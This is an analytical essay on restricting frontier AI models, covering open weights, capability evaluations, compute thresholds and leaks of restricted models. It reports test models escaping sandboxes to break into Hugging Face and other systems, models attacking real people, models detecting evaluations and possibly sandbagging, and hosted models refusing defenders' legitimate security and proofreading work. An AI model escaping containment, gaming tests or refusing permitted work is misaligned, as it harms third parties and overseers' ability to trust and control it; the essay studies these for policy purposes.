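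Hugging Face first tried to analyze the attack log with frontier models through their developers' commercial services. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the services blocked the requests. The log was full of real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards could not distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out. Hugging Face then ran the analysis on its own servers with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai. The work took hours instead of the usual days, and it did not require sending the attacker's data or the stolen credentials outside the company.

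Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, called the Hugging Face incident the strongest case yet that unequal access to models is making software harder to secure. He also complains in *OpenAI's accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* (Willison, 2026) that Claude Fable 5 refused to proofread the article, and he suspects that constraints meant to make people safer may be making them less safe. Hugging Face was more cautious, advising defenders to have a capable model ready on their own machines before an attack but adding that its experience was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. That caveat is to the company's credit, since its business depends on open models.

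Kapoor and colleagues noted in 2024 that using a hosted model to look for flaws is not necessarily misuse. A provider that wants to block attackers therefore has to distinguish them from people doing nearly identical work for good reasons. A stricter filter will stop more attackers but also refuse more defenders.

Hugging Face could reach the hosted models, but their safeguards blocked the work, so limited release was not the obstacle. A ban on Chinese open models could have made GLM-5.2 unavailable, and American AI executives were publicly arguing against such a ban that same month. A rule that covered only the most capable models might well have left it available. The episode is therefore good evidence against broad bans but weaker evidence about holding back a single exceptional model.

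The usual answer to the defenders' complaint is trusted access, in which a provider vets security teams and gives them more freedom than the general public. After the incident, OpenAI (2026) admitted Hugging Face to its Trusted Access for Cyber programme and encouraged other defenders to apply, but this came too late to help in the first days of the investigation. Companies tend to discover they need this access during an attack, when an application that takes a week is useless. Providers could enrol many more organisations in advance, or approve emergency requests within hours.

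Even under a fast programme, an investigator who uses a hosted model has to send it the logs, which may contain passwords, customer records or details of unfixed weaknesses. Some organisations cannot or will not do that. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* advises security teams to test their AI tools on real malicious material before they need them, and to keep a local or open-weight option. The two approaches seem to work better together than alone.

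### Power in a few hands

Trusted access also gives the provider a good deal of power, because the provider decides who counts as a defender. That choice can determine whose software gets repaired first, as with Anthropic's selection of partners for Project Glasswing. Published criteria and a way to appeal would make this fairer, but a private company would still decide who gets access.

On 24 July 2026 a group of companies made a broader version of this complaint in an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). They argued that closed models can be breached, be misused or fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect, that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure, and that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use. The signatories accepted that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" and that altered copies are hard to trace.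 They asked policymakers to avoid premature restrictions, give startups and researchers more computing power, and leave room for legitimate distillation (training one model on another's outputs).

The letter had 25 signatories on the day it came out, when Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, promoted it (Fortune, 2026). By 2 August it had 235 (Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*), and Microsoft later put the number above 270.

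Most of them stand to gain from open weights. Nvidia and AMD sell the chips that run open models, Microsoft and Amazon rent out servers, Meta and Mistral publish models, and many of the smaller signatories build products on models they did not have to train. Google and OpenAI are more surprising signatories, because free models compete with the access they sell. Their support could therefore count for more, though signing a letter is easy. Fortune's *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (2026) questions whether the companies were sincere, and notes that OpenAI's Greg Brockman made his opposition to a ban clear without quite stating it. Anthropic, whose business is selling access to hosted models, is not on the list.

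In December, the Business Software Alliance (BSA), which represents enterprise software companies, also urged lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models, citing benefits across industries, including lower AI costs (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*). In August, the group had called on governments to judge how an organisation uses a model, regardless of how the developer released it, and to keep federal purchasing open to products built on open-weight models (BSA, 2026, *Supporting Choice in the AI Model Ecosystem*). BSA's members buy AI as well as sell it, so cheaper models help them directly.

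This doesn't make the signatories wrong, and companies that sell hosted models have the opposite interest. But a claim about competition from people who profit by it needs other support. Kapoor and colleagues provide some by pointing out that when many products depend on the same model, a single flaw can affect all of them at once. They compare this to Meltdown and Spectre, two attacks on computer processors that created an enormous security problem because so many machines used chips of the same few designs. Users of open models can adapt them in different directions, which should make their failures less uniform. They can also decide what a model may discuss, while the developer of a closed model sets one rule for everybody.

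However, open models can cause the same kind of dependence. Tse and colleagues warn that a large share of all applications may be built on a few open base models, and that an unresolved flaw would then spread to all of those applications, with the publisher unable to make anyone install a fix. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that opening the weights also does little about the supply of computing hardware, the most concentrated part of the industry.

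A general rule against open weights would leave governments in poorer countries that cannot train their own models to rent from a foreign company or do without. Without such a rule, they can download a small model, adapt it to a local language and run it on the servers they have. Gomes cites research on how unevenly computing hardware is spread. It found public cloud regions in only 39 countries, 30 of which offered the specialised chips that AI needs. The United States and China together had 49 regions with such chips, and the rest of the world had 52.

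A narrower restriction would harm such a country much less, because the country could keep using small and medium-sized models while developers withheld only the few that are best at attacking computer networks. Competing developers and security researchers who need the very best model lose the most from a narrow rule, and their losses are real. Objections about concentration apply fully only to broad restrictions, but a narrow limit could accidentally become a broad ban if a government never revises its threshold, as each year's ordinary models overtake the previous year's exceptional ones.

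### Harm from models nobody had shared

Five days after Hugging Face announced an intrusion, OpenAI disclosed that its own models had carried it out while it was testing their hacking abilities. They included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release.

To measure the most the models could do, OpenAI had reduced their tendency to refuse and switched off the filters it uses in its public products. The models were supposed to solve a set of security problems in an isolated environment, and nobody had asked them to attack a real company. But they found a way out, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for the answers. In the process they also got into four accounts on other companies' services.

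*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) recounts how OpenAI contacted Hugging Face after an internal investigation to ask it to revoke some credentials. OpenAI realised that its models were behind the attack only when it learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) lists OpenAI's lack of awareness among the main points of the company's later 37-page report.

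The incident is very unlikely to have been a publicity stunt. Hugging Face had documented the intrusion before anyone knew whose models were involved, and in August the research organisations METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page analysis of the key week. Their work is not wholly independent, because OpenAI asked them to do it and set the dates they examined. In July, SANS Internet Storm Center had fairly urged readers to treat the first account sceptically, since a story about a model too powerful to contain also advertises the model. It also fairly noted that a test without safeguards shows the upper limit of what a model can do, which can be far from the behaviour of a public product.

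Other developers have reported incidents similar to OpenAI's. In September 2026, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* described four cases in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems during security tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. CNN and The Indian Express reported that Meta and Google had also confirmed that their models had broken into companies' systems during testing.

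A limit on who may download or use a model would not have prevented any of this. The OpenAI prototype had no outside users, which is the most restricted level of access there is. Restriction could even add to the problem if it keeps powerful models longer inside companies, where few outsiders can examine them or check how well the company contains them. The signatories of the July letter had warned about failures that outsiders cannot detect, and an outsider detected this one only because it was the victim.

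Supporters of restriction can reply that limits on sharing affect what happens after an accident during testing, though they were never meant to prevent one. OpenAI deactivated the prototype, encrypted it and cut off its researchers' access. If the weights had been public, OpenAI could have done this only to its own copy, and anyone else could have repeated the experiment with a target of their choosing. Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of their framework because they see no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse. The incident partly supports them, because it happened at a closed company, but it also shows how much easier recovery is when one organisation holds every copy.

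The incident calls for better control of models during development: stronger isolation, monitoring that stays on when the safeguards are off, and a duty to report failures. On 23 July two members of the US Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require large developers to be able to slow down, suspend or shut off their most powerful models on the order of the Secretary of Homeland Security. They cited the Hugging Face intrusion as an example of the danger. Yet according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the bill's reporting duty covers only a short list of severe events, and only when they happen outside structured testing. A developer whose models did the same thing again during a test might not have to report it.

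## Can tests show which models should be restricted?

A developer that wants to hold back only its dangerous models has to identify them before outsiders use them, mainly through capability evaluations. These can give good evidence that a model is dangerous, as they did with Mythos Preview's hacking abilities, but they are much worse at showing that a model is harmless, which a developer would most like to know before publishing weights.

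### From a threat to a release decision

The process starts with a threat model, which describes who might use an AI system to cause a disaster and how. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the policies of twelve companies. The threats they cover most often are biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research.

The developer then sets a capability threshold, the level of ability at which the threat becomes realistic enough to need stronger protection. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy set one threshold at the ability to "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A higher threshold was the ability to substantially help a moderately resourced state's weapons programme.

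The tests come next, and Zhang divides them into three main kinds. Automated tests give every model the same questions or tasks. In expert red-teaming, specialists try to get dangerous help out of the model. In an uplift trial, some people work with the model and others without it, and the testers compare the results. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, describes an ambitious uplift trial in which novices simulate the main steps of a biological attack.

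Tests can miss some of what a model can do, so a careful developer adds a safety margin. If the danger begins at a score of 80% on some test, and the testers think better tools could later add 15 points, the developer should act once a model scores 65%.

If a model crosses the threshold, the developer takes measures it chose in advance, an arrangement known as an if-then commitment. The developer might limit the model to verified users or keep it from the public entirely. Under its framework, OpenAI does not deploy a model rated "High" until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk, and a "Critical" rating requires safeguards even during development. Developers also test the safeguards, and people can disagree about those results too, as they did over a jailbreak of Claude Fable 5.

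OpenAI's framework measures how much more a model helps novices than the tools available in 2021 did, which keeps the baseline for marginal risk from shifting. Google DeepMind similarly uses a world without generative AI as its baseline.

But the policies have gaps. METR found that nine of the twelve policies included capability thresholds, nine included conditions for halting deployment, and only seven committed to bringing out a model's full capabilities during testing. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they define and assess their thresholds, but does not set the thresholds. Open Philanthropy, a funder of AI safety research, warned that if-then commitments rely on accurate evaluations, and that evaluations were not on track for that role.

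### What testers fail to bring out

A test score is a lower bound on what a model can do, because someone else may get more out of the same model with more time or with better prompts, tools or scaffolds. A scaffold is software around a model that lets it work in steps, for example by running a command, reading the result and trying again. Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) therefore made separate forecasts for low and high elicitation, which is the effort testers make to bring out the most a model can do.

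*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson et al., 2023) reviewed such techniques and estimated how much extra training compute would have produced the same gains. Most improved a model as much as a more than fivefold increase in training compute would have, and some as much as a more than twentyfold increase. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

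Hacking tests show a similar pattern. *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (Turtayev et al., 2024) reports a score of 95% on a set of high-school-level security problems, compared with 29% and 72% for two earlier teams. The teams used different models, so elicitation does not explain the whole difference. Still, the method behind the 95% score was simple, combining good prompts, ordinary tools and several attempts at each problem. An estimate of the danger based on the 29% score would have been far too low within a year.

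Scaffolding has continued to matter as models have improved. According to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report*, the institute found that it was still a key factor in advancing frontier AI capabilities.

Outside testers can also mistake a refusal for an inability. A model that declines to write an attack program scores zero even if it could write an excellent one. A forum discussion of an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, raised this concern about the UK institute's apparently shallow access. Google DeepMind, by contrast, had let outside groups turn its safety filters down or off. Users also have far more time than testers and can use elicitation techniques invented after the tests.

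More thorough elicitation makes a test more realistic but also riskier. In a cyber evaluation it reported on in August 2026, the UK institute (AISI) gave AI agents internet access because a real attacker would have it. In a small number of runs, the agents used that access to act against real people. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute responded by adding real-time monitoring and tightening limits on internet access. These changes are sensible, but an agent with less access may do less in a test than it could for an attacker, so testers may need a larger safety margin.

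### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Testers of an open-weight model need to know what it could do after someone has tampered with it. OpenAI tried to find this out by tampering with its own gpt-oss models before it released them in August 2025.

In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe a method they call malicious fine-tuning. For biology, they trained gpt-oss on tasks related to creating biological threats and let it browse the web. For hacking, they trained it to solve capture-the-flag problems, which require breaking into a system to find a hidden piece of text. They then compared the altered models with other open and closed models.

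The altered gpt-oss still did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had rated below "High" in both fields. It might let people do slightly more in biology than other open-weight models could, but it did not substantially advance the frontier. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

The differences were sometimes small. Zhang notes that on a test of practical laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting, gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two models, scored only 1.2 percentage points below o3. Leading open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot AI did about as well. Zhang stresses that the release could add to biological risk, while OpenAI stressed that the addition would be small, and both are fair readings of the results.

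OpenAI had more skill and computing power than most attackers, so the test had some safety margin. But it estimated the worst that OpenAI could do with the methods of August 2025, and people who downloaded the weights can apply any technique invented since. The conclusion also depends on OpenAI having rated o3 correctly. If the threshold was too high, a model weaker than o3 could still be dangerous.

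### Models that recognise a test

Testers face another problem when a model can detect that it is being tested. The UK institute found that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. The finding comes from the work behind AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), and the Chinese outlet 凤凰网科技 also reported it in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). OpenAI acknowledges that its newer models can often detect tests too, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). Constantin's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (2026) reports that Neo Research found the same ability in Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

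A model's ability to recognise tests matters most for alignment tests, which examine what the model tends to do, such as whether it deceives users or works around instructions. If a model behaves well whenever it detects a likely test, its good behaviour in tests is poor evidence of how it will behave elsewhere.

A calculation with assumed numbers shows how little testers can learn from a pass if a bad model can recognise the test. Suppose the testers think there is a 10% chance that a model would misbehave seriously in real use. Their test exposes such a model 80% of the time, and a well-behaved model always passes. After a pass, the chance that the model is bad falls from 10% to about 2%. But if a bad model recognises the test 90% of the time and behaves perfectly whenever it does, a pass lowers the chance only to about 9%.

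The 96% figure does not show that Mythos 5.2 was in this position, because a model can consider that it might be in a test and then act as it would have anyway. Another measure comes closer to the effect on behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic examined the model's internal workings during its behavioural audits for cases where awareness of a test had shaped a real choice. Anthropic found a clear connection between the two in 43% of the transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models.

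Even that figure doesn't show whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. cheema fairly criticizes Anthropic for offering little or no estimate of either. Testers could roughly estimate both by running the same scenario with and without obvious signs of a test, although the version without them has to be convincing.

Bad behaviour in a test is still informative. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) studied an incident in which an earlier model, Mythos 5, tried to attack real people during one of the UK institute's cyber evaluations. When they recreated the situation, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of a simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend that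 evaluators treat such behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

Evaluation awareness affects capability tests less. If a model writes a working attack during a test, it has that ability whether or not it thinks it is being tested. A low score could be misleading if the model deliberately underperformed, but testers can try to bring out the hidden ability by fine-tuning the model on the task. So when testers assess whether a model could help someone build a weapon, evaluation awareness is a smaller worry than failing to draw out the model's full ability. It is a serious worry when they assess whether the model itself will act against its users or developer.

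### When scores do not predict harm

High scores can also mislead. A model may answer questions about laboratory work as well as an expert and still not help a beginner do the work.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, February 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory, run between June and August 2025. One group could use AI models and the other had only the internet. The participants tried tasks that together modelled the process of building a virus from its genetic material.

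Access to the models made no statistically significant difference to the main result. About four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core set of tasks, compared with about five in the internet group (6.6%). The AI group had somewhat higher success rates on four of the five individual tasks, but none of those differences was significant either. From the pooled data, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

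That interval is wide, ranging from a moderate hindrance to more than a doubling of success. The trial is good evidence against a dramatic effect, such as most novices becoming able to do the work, but it cannot rule out an effect that would matter in assessing the risk of a rare and catastrophic crime.

Zhang reports that the best models of that same summer scored within five percentage points of the estimated level of human experts on the test of practical laboratory knowledge that OpenAI used for gpt-oss. But the laboratory trial suggests that manual skill, patience and knowing which question to ask still mattered a lot, so a high score on that test may not mean that AI can turn a beginner into a competent assistant.

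The models of December 2026 are much more capable than those in the trial, so its results cannot settle anything about them. The trial also did not study experts, although several companies' higher thresholds concern help to people who already have training. Some newer evidence about those people comes from Anthropic's tests of Mythos 5.2, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes at length in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Participants used the model on research problems for up to 16 hours. Graders estimated that reproducing their work without it would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 days for work done with the earlier Opus 5.5. In a scenario about viruses that infect bacteria, 13 of 16 participants thought they could not have finished in time without the model.

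However, no report scored higher than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model reviewed literature and analysed data well, but it overestimated how novel its ideas were and often failed to identify which technical details mattered. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed its second biology threshold.

Mowshowitz agrees with that decision but asks what result would have changed it, and describes such assessments as ultimately "a function of vibes". A threshold has a serious weakness if no one can say what result would cross it. If 15 working days is acceptable, a developer should be able to say in advance whether 30 or 60 would be. Otherwise the testers may recognise a dangerous jump only after it has happened.

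### Training compute as a substitute for tests

Because capability tests are slow and open to interpretation, lawmakers have often used a simpler measure, the number of arithmetic operations needed to train the model. A developer can estimate this before training begins, and it does not depend on anyone's skill at prompting.

A common rule of thumb is that the main stage of training takes six operations per weight for each token (a word or piece of a word). A model with 100 billion weights trained on 20 trillion tokens would need about 1.2 × 10^25 operations, which is just above the European Union's threshold and far below California's.

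| Rule or proposal | Training operations | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 | The law presumes that the model poses systemic risk, and the developer must evaluate it, reduce the risks and report serious incidents |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10^26 | The law counts the model as a frontier model, and a developer with over $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework |
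| Anthropic's proposal since June 2026 | 10^25 | Regulation would cover models of this size from large developers |

None of these thresholds prohibits a developer from sharing a model, but a dangerous model that falls below them may reach the public without anyone being required to test it.

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had trained most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier of AI capabilities, with fewer than 10^26 operations. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish attributed many recent gains to better algorithms and argued that relying on the 10^26 threshold alone had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation (IT之家, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026).

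This is strong evidence that a threshold of 10^26 operations is too high to catch every leading model, but it does not show that the threshold missed the most dangerous ones. In *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) drew worrying conclusions for international agreements that depend on monitoring compute. A commenter pointed out in reply that "most" does not mean all, so the Mythos and Fable models could have used more than 10^26 operations. Outsiders cannot tell whether they did, because Anthropic has not published a figure for each model.

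Lowering the threshold would help for a while. If better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given ability to a third every year, a model that needs 10^26 operations today would need only 10^25 in about two years, and the new threshold would have the same problem as the old one. A lower threshold also covers more harmless models. Anthropic says the change would affect it more than most developers because it trains more efficiently, which counts a little in favour of its proposal. But developers mostly keep their training compute secret, so outsiders can't check this.

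Some AI developers are considering a different proxy, pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before it learns to follow instructions and use tools. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that laboratories use it, along with other measurements, to set common limits on how fast they advance. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit. Pretraining loss is measured before reinforcement learning, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems, so two models with the same loss could differ a lot in how well they hack.

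Compute seems most useful as a first filter for choosing which models need proper testing. The EU AI Act partly takes this approach. The European Commission can designate a model below the compute threshold as posing systemic risk, and the developer of a model above it can argue that the model poses no such risk.

### The cost of missing one model

Even a good test will miss some dangerous models, and a miss becomes more likely as more of them are tested. If a test catches 90% of dangerous models and developers test ten such models independently, the chance of catching all ten is 0.9^10, or about 35%. The table shows how this chance changes with the test's detection rate.

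| Dangerous models the test catches | Chance of catching all ten | Average number missed |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 11% | 2 |
| 90% | 35% | 1 |
| 95% | 60% | 0.5 |
| 99% | 90% | 0.1 |

Developers use similar methods that tend to miss the same things, so their tests are not independent. In the extreme case, a test with a 90% detection rate would catch all ten models nine times in ten and miss all ten the rest of the time. The average number missed would still be one, but a single undiscovered elicitation technique could cause every developer's test to fail at once.

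Evaluators can catch more dangerous models by widening the safety margin, but they will also flag more harmless ones. If ten of 100 new models are dangerous, a test that catches 90% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 10% of the others would restrict nine harmless models. If the evaluators widen the margin until the test catches 99%, it might wrongly flag 30% of the others, or 27 harmless models. That would raise the chance of catching all ten from 35% to 90%, but about three quarters of the restricted models would be harmless. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how bad one miss would be and how much the restrictions would harm researchers, defenders and ordinary users.

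Testing again later is the other usual remedy. The policies METR compared typically call for evaluations during training and before and after deployment. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy also called for a new assessment once six months' worth of fine-tuning and other elicitation improvements had built up. Retesting works well for a hosted model, which the developer can still change or withdraw, but once the weights are public, a later test is useful only for warning defenders.

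Retesting also requires available testers. After its incident, the UK institute paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations, and it did not announce until 1 October that it could resume most of its evaluation activity. A release rule that depends on one outside institute would have to specify what happens during such a pause.

A harder problem is that tests are becoming too easy for the best models. If a model fails a difficult test, that is some evidence of the limits of its ability, provided the testers did enough to draw out its best performance. But a nearly perfect score doesn't set an upper limit on what the model can do. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that companies justify releases partly by such upper limits on risk. It suggests testing models on problems that nobody has solved. Those would be hard enough, but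 progress on open problems in mathematics is little evidence of whether a model can help grow a pathogen.

In February 2026, after extensive evaluations, Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 might help moderately resourced states develop weapons of mass destruction, according to Zhang. The company warned that ruling out the next threshold "may soon be difficult or impossible". The same month, the machine learning professor David Krueger told the Canadian House of Commons that existing tests could show that an AI system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe".

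If Krueger is right, which models are restricted depends largely on who bears the burden of proof. Requiring developers to prove a model safe before release would keep nearly every new frontier model restricted, while requiring regulators to prove it dangerous before restricting it would let through every dangerous model the tests miss. It makes more sense to vary the burden with the kind of release. An inconclusive test result can be good enough for a hosted service that the developer monitors and can shut down, but it is a poor basis for publishing the same model's weights.

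## Do restricted models stay with their permitted users?

A developer that restricts access to a model usually still lets some people use it, and those people can give others access. If someone posts the weights online, the developer cannot take them back, but it can cut off unauthorised users of a hosted model once it notices them. News reports tend to call both kinds of event leaks.

### LLaMA and Miqu

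In February 2023 Meta released LLaMA, a language model whose largest version had 65 billion weights, under a noncommercial research licence. Researchers had to apply for the weights, and Meta decided case by case. On 3 March, a week after Meta began taking requests, someone posted a file-sharing link to the model on the forum 4chan, according to Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online*.

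Meta did not deny the leak. Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* quotes a spokesperson who acknowledged that some people had "tried to circumvent the approval process" but defended sharing models with researchers. Meta also sent takedown requests, and one copy on the code-hosting site GitHub went offline. The requests did little to stop the model from spreading on file-sharing networks, where users send pieces of a file directly to one another and no single website hosts it.

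In a U.S. Senate (2023) letter, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley asked Meta how many researchers it had approved, how it had vetted them, and whether it had considered letting them use the model on Meta's own servers. They thought Meta should have known that the weights would spread, which was a fair criticism because Stable Diffusion's weights had leaked in much the same way the year before. The senators also doubted that Meta minded the leak much, because its chief AI scientist had called open models key to its commercial success. Meta later published the weights of the next version, Llama 2, so LLaMA is probably a case of weak restrictions that the developer had little reason to strengthen.

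Mistral, a French AI company, shared a model with far fewer recipients. In January 2024 a user called "Miqu Dev" uploaded an unfamiliar model to Hugging Face, and a link appeared on 4chan the same day. The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* reports that it beat every language model except GPT-4 on one benchmark. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, soon said that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer had leaked it. VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model* quotes Mensch as saying it was an old model that Mistral had trained from Llama 2 to start working quickly with a few selected customers.

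The leaked copy was watermarked and quantised (compressed by storing each weight less precisely). It isn't clear whether the watermark led Mistral to the customer. Mistral left the model online, and Mensch joked that the poster "might consider attribution". A takedown would have achieved little by then. When someone suggested one in a thread on the model's page titled *Ethical issue(s)*, one user promised to upload the model again and another was already sharing it by torrent.

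A few customers can mean a lot of employees, and Mistral had presumably vetted the companies without meeting everyone who could open the file.

### Mythos Preview

Anthropic gave the organisations in Project Glasswing hosted access to Claude Mythos Preview without sharing the weights. This was meant to give defenders a head start. Two weeks after the announcement, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that outsiders had also been using the model.

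Most of the details came from one unnamed person, who showed Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration. According to this source, a handful of people in a private online forum had gained access to Mythos on 7 April, the day of the announcement, and had used it regularly since. One of them worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models. The source also said the group had not used Mythos for hacking and could access other unreleased Anthropic models.

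At the time, Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a vendor's environment, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026). The company had no sign that the activity had gone beyond the vendor or affected its own systems.

Anthropic published the outcome in its risk report that August, which The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes. After an outside tip in April, Anthropic had confirmed that a few contractors at data-labelling vendors, which supply people to rate and correct a model's answers, had used models outside their assigned work. One of the models was Mythos Preview, and the access had stayed open for several weeks. The month, the model and the type of vendor all match, so this is almost certainly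 the incident Bloomberg reported. Anthropic has therefore confirmed the unauthorized use, but the claim that nobody used the model for hacking came from Bloomberg's source, who seems to have been close to the group and had good reason to make it.

Accounts differ on how quickly Anthropic reacted. *China may have accessed Mythos* (O'Brien, 2026) says the group had access for two weeks before Anthropic discovered it and cut it off. But on 23 April, *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) relayed Bloomberg's report that the group still had access. Either way, Anthropic learned of the problem from outside. In *Anthropic's Mythos breach was humiliating* (Hart, 2026), the security researcher Lukasz Olejnik says the company could log and track use of the model, which should have let it spot intruders in such a small rollout.

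The group may have gained access partly because Anthropic had overlooked the platforms that the contractors misused. The company admitted that its previous risk report, from February, "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface", The Next Web reports. Stricter vetting of the Glasswing partners would not have kept the group out, because it came in through a supplier.

### Why a longer list leaks more

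David Lindner, the chief information security officer at Contrast Security, was not surprised. He told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people across the 40 or so companies probably had access to Mythos, and that each addition to the group made a leak more likely.

Suppose that each of N people has the same chance p of leaking the model in a given year, whether on purpose or by accident, and that these events are independent. The chance that nobody leaks it is (1 − p)^N, so the chance of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − p)^N. Nobody has good data on p. The table uses an assumed p of 0.05%, or one person in 2,000 each year, and also shows results for 0.01%.

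| People with access | Chance of a leak within a year if p = 0.05% | If p = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.5% | 0.5% |
| 500 | 22% | 5% |
| 3,000 | 78% | 26% |
| 10,000 | 99% | 63% |

To make a list of 3,000 people as safe as a list of 50, the developer would have to make each person 60 times less likely to leak. Ending the restriction after only four months would also lower the chance of a leak from the longer list, from 78% to about 39%. This supports using restrictions to delay a model's spread much more than it supports using them to contain the model.

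The assumption of independence is wrong in several ways. People at the same company share systems and habits, so one weakness can expose all of them. If the average risk per person stays the same, this clustering makes a leak less likely than the formula implies, but a leak may involve more accounts. In the extreme case, where 3,000 people work at 60 organisations and at each one either everybody leaks or nobody does, the chance of a leak is only about 3%.

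Suppliers add a separate risk, because their employees may not be on the developer's list. If 50 permitted users bring a 2.5% risk and a vendor adds an independent 5%, the total is about 7%, and shortening the list could not bring it below 5%. The value of p can also change. Publicity may raise it. Tim Mackey of the security firm Black Duck told SiliconANGLE that Anthropic's publicity for Mythos had effectively challenged people to get in. A developer will presumably tighten its controls after the first incident, which would lower p for the remaining users.

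The formula fits weights best, since one public leak ends the restriction. For a hosted model, the number and length of incidents matter more. With 3,000 people and the higher value of p, a developer should expect 1.5 incidents a year. If the developer takes two weeks to notice each one, outsiders get about three weeks of use a year. If it notices within a day, outsiders get at most a day and a half. Good detection could therefore help more than a shorter list of permitted users.

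### Remedies and what they cost defenders

The most effective remedy is to host the model and keep the weights, as the senators suggested to Meta. This doesn't suit researchers who need the weights themselves or defenders with confidential material.

A developer can also use fewer vendors and give fewer people standing access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a company-wide security effort that began in early April, as the contractors were getting into Mythos. Anthropic cut the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data, and temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work.

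Anthropic introduced rules for outside partners later, after Claude models attacked real systems during tests. It asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to practices such as keeping access keys outside the test environment and monitoring runs as they happen. These practices were mainly meant to contain the models, but they should also make it harder for people to use someone else's access. At the end of August, nearly five months after Project Glasswing began, Anthropic was still developing similar practices for partners using Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview.

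A shorter list leaves out defenders. In April, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect the country's critical systems, had no access to Mythos Preview, while the forum group was reportedly using it to build simple websites (Tech Brew, *A random Discord group got Anthropic's Mythos before CISA did*, 2026). CISA may have been left out for reasons other than caution about leaks, since the National Security Agency and a testing centre at the Commerce Department already had access. But its absence still shows that a short list can miss people who need the model. Anthropic could not give access to everyone it thinks will eventually need such tools and still count on avoiding leaks. At p = 0.05%, a model shared with even 100,000 people would be practically certain to leak within a year.

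Identity checks are a milder measure. A developer can tie each account to a named person and an approved device, so a borrowed password won't work on other devices. The checks won't stop an insider who runs requests for friends, and they add paperwork for volunteers who maintain important software.

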